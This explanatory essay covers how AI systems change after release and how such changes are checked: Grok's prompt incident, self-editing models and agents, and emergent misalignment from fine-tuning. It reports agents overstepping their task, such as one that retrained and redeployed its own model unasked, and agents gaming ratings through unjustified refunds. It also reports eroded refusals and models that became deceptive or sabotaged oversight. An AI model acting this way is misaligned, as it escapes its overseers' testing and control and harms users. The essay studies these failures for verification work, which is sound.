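In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blamed an update late on 7 July that had added outdated instructions to the bot. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off. In a passage quoted by Wccftech, xAI calls the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

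xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. The last two look harmless, and in most conversations they probably are. In a thread full of hate speech, however, reflecting the tone meant producing more of it.

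Standing instructions are part of the network's input. In the one-weight network from the first section, suppose the instructions add a number s to every input, so that y = 0.9(x + s). With s = 0, the output never exceeds 0.9 for x between 0 and 1. If someone changes s to 0.2, the output at x = 1 is 1.08, which is over the limit of 1, although the weight is the same. The old proof is still correct for inputs up to 1, but the network now receives inputs up to 1.2.

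A proof that covered every possible input would still hold after any change of instructions. Nobody has such a proof for a chatbot, so developers rely on testing samples of inputs, usually under one set of instructions. xAI says it tests both the model and the complete bot before a release. Those test results could all have been accurate without covering the text Grok was given on 8 July.

xAI's explanation warrants caution. The company had also just changed Grok's published instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Because the two sets of changes came so close together, outsiders could not tell how much each contributed. An expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* doubted that Musk's first explanation,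 that Grok was too compliant with users, fully accounted for the posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the company's account a flimsy excuse, because the problem appeared to come from Musk's efforts to build his own political views into the model.

There is better evidence that instructions can shift a model's answers in general. According to The Decoder, the New York Times tested Grok and found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The shift was largest on government and the economy, while Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A developer therefore can't assume that a new instruction will apply equally to every subject, or only to the subject it mentions.

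Grok had already failed in a similar way in May 2025, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt. Before that statement, outsiders could only guess at the cause. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, told 404 Media that hidden instructions could have unpredictable effects, especially when they conflict with other instructions, but that faulty fine-tuning might also explain the replies. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer would have to test the model again under every set of instructions in use, whereas a change to one bot's instructions affects only that bot.

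In Goedecke's view, OpenAI wanted the GPT-4o update to make users feel good and Musk wanted a more right-wing Grok, but both changes went further than intended. If so, a test has to state a limit as well as a direction. A sycophantic model would easily pass a test for being "more supportive". A more useful test would check that the model agrees with no more than 1 in 100 clearly false claims from a fixed list.

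Faulty instructions are easy to remove. xAI deleted the added lines and had nothing to retrain, because it had not changed the weights. It also deleted the offensive replies, which was sensible because the bot reads earlier posts in a thread before it answers. Preventing a repeat mostly takes ordinary software engineering. A program can assemble the complete text that reaches the model, compare it with the text that the developer tested, and keep the bot from starting if the two differ. To catch an addition like the one of 7 July, this check must run at the last step before the model, after all other code that could add a line.

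## Systems that choose their own updates: SEAL and self-modifying agents

OpenAI, Cursor and xAI decided what to change in their released models, but some systems now make part of that decision themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement as an update that a system both obtains and commits, meaning it works out the change and then puts it into effect. A developer may let a system work out changes but keep control over whether they take effect.

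### How SEAL works

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, present SEAL, a method for putting new information into a model's weights. They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. In their main experiment, the model Qwen2.5-7B reads a short passage and later has to answer questions about it without seeing it. To train the model for this, SEAL repeats four steps:

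1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which the researchers call a self-edit.
2. A program trains an adapter on the passage and the self-edit.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage, and its accuracy becomes the self-edit's score.
4. After five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the program keeps the best one for each passage and fine-tunes the model to write more like it.

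If a passage states that a bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry, a self-edit might add that people crossed by ferry in 1930 and that the bridge did not exist in the 1920s. Training on several versions of a fact seems to help the model recall it.

The adapters in step 2 serve only to score the self-edits. The lasting change comes in step 4 and affects how the model writes study material. When the trained model is given a new passage, it writes a self-edit, and the program trains it on that self-edit.

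In a second experiment, on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the model chose the learning rate for the update, the number of passes through the data, and whether to add rotated or resized copies of the examples.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL's data and settings feed into a fixed update procedure, so the model does not write its own learning rule. The developer can examine that procedure before release and cap the learning rate. The training data are harder to check because they don't exist until the model writes them.

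### Results, cost and forgetting

The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly after training on one passage at a time.

| Training material | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 |
| Passage and self-edits, before SEAL training | 39.7 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 |
| Passage and self-edits, after SEAL training | 47.0 |

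SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is too small to mean much, because the test had only 974 questions and chance alone could easily move each score by a point or two. The wording of the request also affects the score a great deal. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the original Qwen model to rewrite the passage in different ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4 without SEAL training. Two rounds of SEAL training raised that to 55.6. Across the five wordings they tried, the gain from training ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 points.

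After SEAL training, 29 of 40 self-edits led to a correct answer on the puzzles, compared with 8 of 40 before. The 40 self-edits covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers chose because a good hand-written configuration could solve them.

The method requires a lot of computation because every score involves training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Zweiger and colleagues score each self-edit three times to reduce the effect of chance, so one round needs 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 runs and takes about six hours on two H100 processors.

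A model updated with SEAL also forgets some of what it learned earlier. The SEAL paper tested this by updating a model on a series of passages and retesting it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse.

The reward doesn't prevent this, because it counts only questions about the new passage. Suppose self-edit A brings the model to 50 percent on the new questions but lowers its score on old ones by 10 points, while self-edit B brings it to 45 percent and leaves the old score unchanged. A gets the higher reward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest a penalty for losses on earlier tasks. If the developer subtracts λ times the drop in the old score from the reward, A gets 50 − 10λ and B gets 45, so B wins once λ is above 0.5. The penalty covers only what the old questions measure, so if none of them is a harmful request,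 it won't penalize a self-edit for weakening refusals.

When SEAL is deployed, it usually has no answer key for a new passage, so it can't tell whether an update worked. The same problem arises in training when nobody has written questions about a passage, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own. This would save a lot of work, but if the model misread 1931 as 1913, it could put the wrong date in both the self-edit and the answer key, and then score the update as correct.

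### Hope: a learned learning rule

Google's Hope design goes further than SEAL because the network learns part of its own update rule. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a network as a set of nested learning processes, each with its own stream of data. Hope combines a memory system with a module that learns its own update algorithm. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the module to images, explains that the parts of the memory system update at different frequencies so that they retain information over different timescales. The module has five linked memories. One stores content, two produce the keys and values, and the other two control the learning rate and how much old content to retain.

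A simplified version with one fast weight W, as in test-time training, shows what this changes. For a key k and a value v, the update is

new W = r·W − η(W·k − v)·k

Here r is the retention and η is the learning rate. The developer fixes both in ordinary test-time training, but in Hope they come from other memories, which change as the network reads.

If k = 1, v = 2 and r = 1, each update multiplies the error by 1 − η. When η is 0.5, the error halves each time. When η is 2.5, W goes from 0 to 5, then to −2.5, then to 8.75, moving further from 2 at each step. A developer who fixes η at 0.5 has to check stability only once, but if η depends on the text, a proof of stability has to cover every η the network might produce.

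*VisionHOPE* reports that the unrestricted update hindered stability in vision, and adds a scheme to control the step size. In the small example, keeping η between 0 and 1 ensures that the error never grows, whatever input the network has processed. But this limit on the error doesn't show whether the stored content is true or safe.

*Nested Learning* reports promising results for Hope in language modelling, continual learning and long texts. If a program resets all of Hope's memories after each request, a test of the complete system stays valid, for the same reason as with other forms of test-time training.

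### Safety while an agent changes

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and acting on the results. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents' safety changes when they modify themselves to get better at their work. It covers changes to the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows).

The table gives the results for which they also tried a repair. Every figure is a percentage and higher is safer.

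| Change | Measure | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers | above 62.75 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Tools from the internet | Refusals of malicious code | not applicable | 7.3 | 69.0 |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

Several of the models tested had trained themselves with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. All of them became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In a 200-step run tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. Extra safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss in the one model that received it.

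**Memory.** An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of programming tasks and wrote down strategies that had helped, while its weights stayed the same. With those notes in its input, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules recovered 12.5 of the 45 points.

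In a separate test, the researchers wrote 40 case histories in which an action had earned good ratings, each followed by a request for which that action was wrong. One medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 percent of cases. Without these histories in memory, no model did so. Because the researchers designed the histories, the figure doesn't show how often agents would accumulate such memories on their own. But in a 100-round simulation of customer service, an agent did learn a bad habit from its own experience. It gave an unjustified refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with ratings. Its safety had been steady until then but had collapsed by the test at round 60. Retesting every ten rounds, as the researchers did,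 could miss a fault like this for several rounds.

**Tools.** In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. Averaged over eight models, 65.5 percent of the runs were unsafe. Flawed tools caused slightly more of these failures than careless use of sound tools. The experiment did not compare the agent with an earlier version, so it measures how often models write or use tools insecurely, but not whether they became less safe. Shao and colleagues proposed scanning each new tool and checking it again before reuse, but did not test this.

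They also made 371 test samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular software projects, and offered these to agents as possible tools. The best model refused 7.3 percent of the samples. Asking it to assess safety first raised this to 69.0 percent, but it still accepted almost a third. A developer would also need to check how many harmless projects the more cautious agent refuses.

**Workflow.** A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving an agent's coding workflow. In the resulting workflow, the agent made three separate attempts and then selected an answer. Although this looked harmless, the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The three attempts and the selection step can account for most of this drop. If each attempt independently has a 36.3 percent chance of refusal, and the selection step always picks an answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all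 three attempts do, which has a probability of 0.363³, or 4.8 percent. In the examples that Shao and colleagues examined, the selection step did favour more detailed and more harmful answers. Prompting it to consider safety reversed about a quarter of the drop.

A test of the model alone would have missed the changes to memory and workflow. A test of coding performance would not have flagged them as a problem either, because they were meant to improve coding.

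### An agent that replaced its own model

In September 2026, the security laboratory Irregular reported a staged case in which an agent changed the weights it was running on. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, a Qwen model powered both a coding agent and the application the agent maintained. The application translated ordinary requests into a made-up query language called kelp. The testers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers to kelp queries, asked it to make sure the application handled them, and gave it full command-line access. They did not ask it to train or replace a model.

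The agent left the application's code alone. It fine-tuned the model and deployed the new version, which also became the agent's own model.

Irregular had planted six invented strings in the training data. The new model could reproduce an access key, an email address and a home address, but not the other three. Anyone able to question the model might get information from files they had no permission to open. In another test, retraining removed a refusal that Irregular had trained into the model.

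The experiment shows that an agent can do this, but not how often agents would do it in ordinary use. Irregular chose the shared model, the planted strings and the wide permissions, and TechRadar doesn't report how many runs there were. Fine-tuning was also a reasonable way to teach a model a language it had never seen. The agent may have chosen it as the most direct way to fulfill the request, without aiming to change itself.

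The motive makes little difference to verification. After the deployment, the old model's tests no longer covered the application or the agent, and the person who had asked for a repair might not have known. A developer can prevent this by denying the agent permission to replace the running weights. The agent could still save a proposed version elsewhere, and a separate release program could load only versions that had passed testing.

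### Proof before change

Some twenty years earlier, Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a much stricter rule in *Gödel Machines*, where a program can change any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is useful. The program starts with a utility function, which scores each possible outcome, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code and what it knows about its surroundings. A proof searcher then looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it will increase the expected score.

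The proof must show that switching now is better than continuing to search, since a better rewrite might turn up later. Schmidhuber can therefore claim that each rewrite is the best choice overall, not just an improvement on the current code, given the axioms and the utility function.

Some rewrites are easy to prove useful. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, which takes n − 1 additions. Replacing this with n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three operations. If every operation takes equally long, a few lines of algebra prove that the new version is faster for every n above 4.

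If the rewrite changes a language model's weights to give customers better answers, the proof would need an exact definition of "better", axioms about which questions customers will ask, and a way to follow the effect of billions of weights. Even then, a proof might not exist, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber's claim about speed-ups applies only where their usefulness "is provable at all". The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision* calls such proofs nearly impossible to implement in practice.

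A proof would not settle validation either. If the utility function rewards customer approval, the machine could prove that flattery is an improvement. The requirement for proof may also be temporary. Schmidhuber notes in a later overview, *2006* (2007), that a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher, provided the machine first proves that this is best.

### Testing each successor

Most systems based on this idea replace the proof with a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, writes new versions of its own Python code, tests them on programming tasks and archives the successful ones. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* reports that the system's success rate on the benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent in a two-week run that cost about $22,000.

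A test covers only a sample of tasks, so when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many versions, that score tends to overstate the version's ability. Suppose an agent solves 50 percent of tasks and produces 100 successors that are all exactly as good. On a test of 100 tasks, each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of the 100 scores will typically be about 62. The developer would see a gain of 12 points even though no successor had improved. On fresh tasks, the chosen version would score about 50.

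*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) guards against this by using separate data for screening edits, deciding whether to accept them and measuring the final result. The model that proposes an edit is never shown the data used to decide whether to accept it. Repeated attempts can still gradually favour edits that happen to suit that data, so the final result needs to be measured on different data.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper, which describes another self-rewriting agent, also found that a high-scoring version could produce worse descendants than a lower-scoring one. The system therefore estimates a version's worth from the results of all its descendants. This estimate helps in choosing which version to develop, but it measures task performance and is not a safety test.

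Predicting further ahead is even harder if the procedure that produces the updates can also change. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes agents that work this way. A developer who has approved 50 good updates from such an agent has less reason to trust the next one, because a different procedure may have produced it.

Xataka's *Los agentes de IA están aprendiendo a mejorar su propio software* reports that researchers added a component that predicts whether a proposed change will make a hyperagent worse and lets the agent revise the change before testing it. On 166 programming tasks that the agents had not used for improvement or selection, the median success rate rose from about 22 percent without the predictor to almost 30 percent with it. The system tests the new version even when the prediction is unfavorable, which is sensible because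 the predictor can be wrong.

### Who approves the update

Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by how much people review a system's changes to itself. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, automatic tests judge the changes while people audit the results and control release. In the third, a closed loop, the system creates, checks and applies its changes without human review. Nearly all the research they surveyed uses the second arrangement. They consider a closed loop most dangerous when the system can also rewrite the test that judges its changes.

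Developers can review every change only if there are few of them. A round of SEAL training creates and scores an adapted model every 29 seconds on average, too fast for anyone to examine each one. These models are temporary, so the developer can focus on reviewing the version that will go into use. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy quoted in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, warns that engineers may become "rubber stamps" if they can't check AI agents' work in time. He suggests judging human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be.

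A preprint from November 2026 makes the choice of who approves a model's updates more pressing. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan and colleagues (2026) had a model with 27 billion weights write code that edited those weights directly, without gradient steps. The following details come from *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the Rio Times' automated newsroom. The model submitted three edits and withdrew five in eight sessions with an outside check before submission. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on 490 maths problems the model had not seen. Smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

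The Rio Times also reports that the researchers want a person to confirm every such model after it has been tested for safety and performance, though their own experiments measured only performance. A reviewer can read the model's code and undo the edit. But the code might only multiply certain weights by 1.02, and a reviewer could easily understand that yet learn almost nothing about whether the edited model still refuses harmful requests. The reviewer also needs test results, which are useful only if the tests are independent.

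Keeping the test questions secret makes the test somewhat independent of the system being tested, but the system must also be unable to change the grading program or the pass mark. A model that grades its own successor may share the successor's mistakes, as with the misread date. Using another company's model reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since both models may have learned the same error from public text.

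Shared judgement is hard to detect from scores alone. In Shao and colleagues' test of tool creation, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged eight models, including itself. It had the lowest rate of unsafe runs, at 56 percent, compared with 60 percent for the next best models. Each model had 25 cases, so the gap is a single case and isn't evidence that the judge favoured itself. Shao and colleagues could have checked for favouritism by having people grade a sample of the same runs without knowing which model produced them.

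## New training on top of old: fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

A developer who fine-tunes a released model usually wants one narrow improvement, such as better answers about a new product, but the training can also change the model's behaviour on subjects that aren't in the new data. The best-studied case began with fine-tuning on programming exercises.

### Insecure code and its controls

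In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could also make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available programming model.

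Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure answers, but each request gave a legitimate reason for wanting them, such as testing a security scanner. Neither control made the models malicious. A reviewer screening training data could not tell the second control from the harmful dataset by reading only the answers.

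Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with stricter grading. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A desire for more power alone did not count. They took 44 questions from Betley and colleagues. Ten were about health and seven invited unethical advice. Others covered dangerous activities, political beliefs or what the model would do as ruler of the world.

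The researchers then had GPT-4o generate wrong advice in eight other subjects, including law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each. Training on any of these sets caused broad misalignment, while training on matching sets of correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

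Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The grading may explain part of this gap, because obviously wrong data produced more absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving wrong answers in four subjects, and the model became misaligned in areas well outside those subjects. The training only scored the model's answers and gave it no harmful examples to copy. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

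Datasets that were only partly bad also caused misalignment. In datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong. For code, a mild effect appeared when three quarters of the examples were bad. Neither figure is a safe limit, because people have deliberately changed models' behaviour by poisoning much smaller shares of the training data.

### Where the effect did not appear

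Wang and colleagues also trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming problems. It scored 0 percent for misalignment on the 44 questions, which were written to detect a different but closely related kind of misalignment. On other tests, it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for text related to the misaligned behaviour and retrieved stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as artificial pairs of instructions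 and responses did. The format of the data apparently matters as well as its subject, so a keyword filter is a weak defence.

Emergent misalignment also occurs in small models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining 99 percent coherent.

### Competing explanations

To find the internal cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into many features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. Theirs had 2.1 million. They

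1. ran GPT-4o on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning;
2. selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most;
3. artificially strengthened each one in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned models;
4. kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

They named the strongest feature "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Vetter and colleagues got similar results in four openly available models, where strengthening a single feature made up to 62 percent of answers misaligned.

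On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. A villain is more likely to write dangerous code, so strengthening that character reduces the loss on the insecure examples, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. The account also fits the control with legitimate requests, since an honest security teacher might write the same flawed code.

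Giordani argues instead that fine-tuning wears away earlier alignment training. He compared three versions of the Qwen programming model: the original, the version trained to be an assistant, and that assistant after training on insecure code. The second version gave a low probability to a harmful answer about killing dangerous humans, while the other two gave it similarly high probabilities.

Wang and colleagues have evidence against the simplest form of this idea. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version did. But that model had still been trained as an assistant, so fine-tuning could have weakened some other part of its alignment.

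Giordani also reports that the insecure examples and the ones with legitimate requests push the weights in orthogonal or opposing directions. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because he subtracted a mean from the slopes before comparing them. If that mean covered both datasets, the subtraction alone would tend to make the slopes look opposed. For example, slopes of 5 and 3 have a mean of 4, so subtracting it leaves +1 and −1, even though both slopes were positive.

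*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. Its evidence comes from questionnaires that models answered while playing various roles. All these accounts could be partly right.

The persona account is the most useful for verification, because a developer can monitor a feature. Activity in the toxic persona feature rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the score on the 44 questions was still zero. It also rose in the model that had learned to cheat. But Wang and colleagues identified the feature using questions that already revealed the problem. Without those questions, the feature was still among the 100 whose activity had risen most, but someone would have to work out which of those were dangerous.

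Researchers can also trace the effect to particular training examples, but the results do not transfer well between models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that models broadly agree on which examples are harmful, but that the most influential ones differ across model families and sizes. A filter tuned for one model may therefore remove the wrong examples for its successor.

### Repair by further training

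Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it again on correct data. Thirty-five steps of four examples each were enough to reduce misaligned answers to 0.1 percent with secure code (a single ambiguous case) and 0.5 percent with correct health advice. Those steps add up to 140 examples, although the paper gives 120.

This is encouraging, but the repaired models still differed from the original. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misaligned behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice improved more in conversation than in its habit of writing insecure code, which had caused the misalignment, and it wrote such code more often than the model repaired with secure code. If the developer still has the released weights, restoring them is a more certain repair than retraining, which makes sense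 mainly when the model has learned something else worth keeping.

### Keeping old abilities during training

Fine-tuning more often makes a network lose an old ability than acquire a malicious character. A network with two weights is enough to illustrate the loss. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its released weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. With these weights, it correctly performs the old task, which is to output 1 for the input (1, 0).

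A new example requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 1). The network outputs 1, so the error is 1 and the slope for each weight is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one gradient step gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. The network now correctly outputs 0 for the new example, but its output for the old example has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

Weights of 1 and −1 would have satisfied both examples, so the network had enough capacity for both. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) makes the same point about larger networks, which can learn two tasks when training alternates between them but forget the first when trained on one after the other.

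**Replay.** The most direct remedy is to mix old examples into the new training. Lourenço et al. (2026), in *Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection*, give the usual loss:

total loss = loss on new data + β × loss on stored old data

Here β sets how much the old data count. If the small network trains on both examples, it settles at 1 and −1 and answers both correctly.

The weak point is the choice of examples to store. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes storing 500 examples from each earlier task and mixing 32 of them into every training step. Lourenço et al. explain a method that gives every past example the same chance of being stored. But if a machine has produced a million readings, and 100 of them recorded a dangerous fault, a random store of 500 has about a 95 percent chance of containing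 none of the 100. Developers should therefore store rare and dangerous cases deliberately.

Replay, which mixes old training texts into later training, can greatly reduce the damage from that training even in small amounts. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) examined a reasoning model whose adapter had trained repeatedly on the same solutions. This model lost an extra 13.1 points when it was later trained on something else. When old training texts made up 6.25 percent of each batch, the extra loss was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The paper did not test replay in its harsher stages of later training. Using a different correct solution each time a problem came up prevented the damage in every stage tested.

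*Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a system that replays more when the loss on old text rises above its original level. It can react only to forgetting that raises this loss. For the Qwen3.5 models, the loss tracked lost abilities less closely, particularly in reasoning, though the method still reduced forgetting substantially.

**Penalising movement of important weights.** Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old data during the new training. After the old task, it estimates how important each weight was and then makes important weights expensive to move:

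total loss = loss on new data + λ × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, called its Fisher information. Developers often estimate it by squaring the slope of the old loss and averaging over the old data.

Suppose the small network starts its old task with both weights at 0. Its slopes are then −1 and 0, so the importances are 1 and 0. The penalty holds w₁ near 1 and leaves w₂ free, and training again settles at 1 and −1.

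This estimate depends on when it is computed. Once the network has learned the old task perfectly, the error and the slopes are zero, so every importance is zero and the penalty disappears. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that computing importance after training had converged gave a penalty about a ten-thousandth the size of the data loss, which had no effect. The researchers moved the calculation to the tenth pass through the data, which they acknowledge is not the standard procedure.

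Replay and EWC can both fail to preserve outputs that users need if the old examples don't cover them. The released network outputs 0 for the input (0, 1), but after training with either method it outputs −1. No old example used that input, so replay did not train on it and EWC gave w₂ no importance.

**Training only an adapter.** The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer's table of weights W stays fixed, and training adjusts two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

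new table = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter has 8 columns in B and 8 rows in A, for a total of 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent of the number in W. A rank-1 adapter has 8,192 weights.

Removing a LoRA adapter restores the released model, as in the one-weight example, but the adapter can greatly change the model's behaviour while attached. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* notes that researchers have produced emergent misalignment even with rank-1 adapters.

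Adapters do not always cause less forgetting than ordinary training. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) finds that some heavily constrained adapters forget little because they learn little. In a single comparison run, training the down-projections directly gave a perplexity of 3.64 on code, compared with 5.82 for standard LoRA (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). But the direct method fitted the new training mixture less well.

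Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small corrections but would be an awkward way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

**Limiting changes in output.** A developer can also penalise the new model for answering differently from the old one. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible answer, it takes the old probability p and the new probability q, and adds up

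p × ln(p/q)

The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and large if the new model almost never gives an answer that the old one often gave.

*InstructReplay* (2026) applies this penalty to replayed assistant answers while a model learns new facts. It compares this method with other kinds of replay and finds that the best balance between learning and forgetting depends on the setting. The penalty protects behaviour on the replayed conversations and similar ones, but the weights can still change a lot.

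Training a network to match its old outputs can also make its confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for 2D XRD Interpretation Using Simulated and Experimental Data* (2026) updated a network that interprets X-ray diffraction images and measured the gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy. The gap averaged 12.0 percentage points after plain fine-tuning and 19.4 after training that relied on matching the old outputs. Replay reduced it to 6.8, and replay combined with matching reduced it to 6.6. Retraining on all the data together reduced it to 0.9 but required more computation.

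### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting. They trained a three-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on supplied answers, with reinforcement learning. At similar scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their scores on unrelated tests, while the models trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much more, especially after training on maths.

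The best predictor was the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the *new* task, so the developer can calculate it without the old training data.

In a small experiment, a network was trained to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. The table gives made-up probabilities for three possible labels for an image of a 4, before training and after two ways of learning the task.

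| Label | Released network | Rewarded for any even label | Trained on the label "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 74% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 98% |
| 7 | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from released network | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

Both trained networks are right 99 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability from the wrong label to the correct ones the network already favoured, while supervised training can push the network toward an answer it rarely gave.

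In the digit experiment, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change explained between 34 and 58 percent, depending on how Shenfeld and colleagues measured it. The measures that reached 58 percent include the Fisher-weighted distance that EWC penalises, so a developer who limits changes to important weights has only a rough guide to what the model will forget. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent, which is enough to make it a useful warning but not to replace a retest.

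In a rival paper, Lai and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to its use of wrong answers, which the model is trained to make less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as full reinforcement learning, while a method that trained on supplied answers, both right and wrong, forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence, though from only one task, that the source of the answers matters more than whether wrong ones are used.

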